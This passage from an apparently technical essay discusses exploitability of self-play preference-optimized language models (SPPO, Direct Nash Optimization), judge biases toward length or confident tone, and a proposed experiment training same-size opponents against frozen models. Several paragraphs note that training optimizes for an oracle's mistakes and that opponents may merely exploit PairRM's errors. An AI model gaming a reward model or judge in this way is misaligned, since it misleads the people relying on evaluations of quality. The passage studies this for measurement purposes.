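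The summarisation tournament contains a milder version of this. Its Condorcet winner ranked only joint sixth by win rate against the starting model, while standard RLHF ranked first. The model trained to beat the starting model won 94.3% of its comparisons with that model but lost to all the other fine-tuned models.

A score below one half is more informative, because it means the baseline beats the model. Without the length adjustment, SPPO's Llama model won 39.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so GPT-4 Turbo won about 60%. Under GPT-4's preferences, the model's exploitability is therefore at least 0.10, apart from sampling error. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.19 for the Mistral model. For Direct Nash Optimization, the bound is about 0.05 under GPT-4o's preferences. All three models had improved but were still some distance from a maximal lottery over all possible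 responses.

A model may fall short of that target because it is too small, rather than because the update rule failed. A model with 8 billion parameters, for example, may be unable to write answers as good as those of a much larger one. Developers could test for this by training an opponent of the same size. If the opponent beats the model, a better policy was possible at that size and training didn't find it.

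A score above one half gives no bound, and it can be too high for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in a fifth of comparisons and judges the rest on quality. A model whose answers are as good as the baseline's but always longer then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. Adjusting for length can correct this bias, but not others, such as a preference for headings or a confident tone.

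The inflation is worse when the judge resembles the oracle. Training optimizes for the oracle's preferences, including its mistakes, and a similar judge makes the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, the same model was both oracle and judge, so the 70–72% fairly measures progress under that model's preferences but is a poor estimate of what people would choose.

### The missing test on open-ended prompts

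No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train an opponent against a frozen self-play model on open-ended prompts and report how often the opponent wins. None appears to compare how often a model gives each answer to such prompts with the probabilities in a maximal lottery. Kim and colleagues' test of group shares on a small Qwen model came closest to this comparison, but it included no Nash method.

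Existing methods are enough to study exploitability. Researchers could freeze a published model, such as the third-round SPPO model, train opponents of the same size against it with PairRM as the oracle, and compare each opponent with the frozen model on 5,000 new prompts. Training opponents against the starting model in the same way would show how much self-play had reduced their advantage. Having people judge the same comparisons would show whether the opponents gave better answers or only exploited PairRM's errors.

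Measuring shares is harder because the model rarely writes the same text twice. Researchers would have to sort responses into kinds, such as arguments for and against a proposal, and measure the share of each kind. With 400 responses to one prompt, a share of one third has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Researchers could then estimate how often each kind beats each other kind, compute the maximal lottery from those win rates, and compare it with the model's shares.

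This works only if responses of the same kind have similar win rates. Otherwise, an opponent could beat the model by always writing the best response of each kind, even when the model's shares match the lottery exactly. The most informative prompts would be those with a stable, uneven cycle among the kinds, because their maximal lottery differs from both a single answer and an even split. Xu and colleagues' counts for GPT-4 Turbo suggest that such prompts may be rare, so the researchers might have to screen thousands of prompts to find them, or use an oracle that combines the preferences of several groups.
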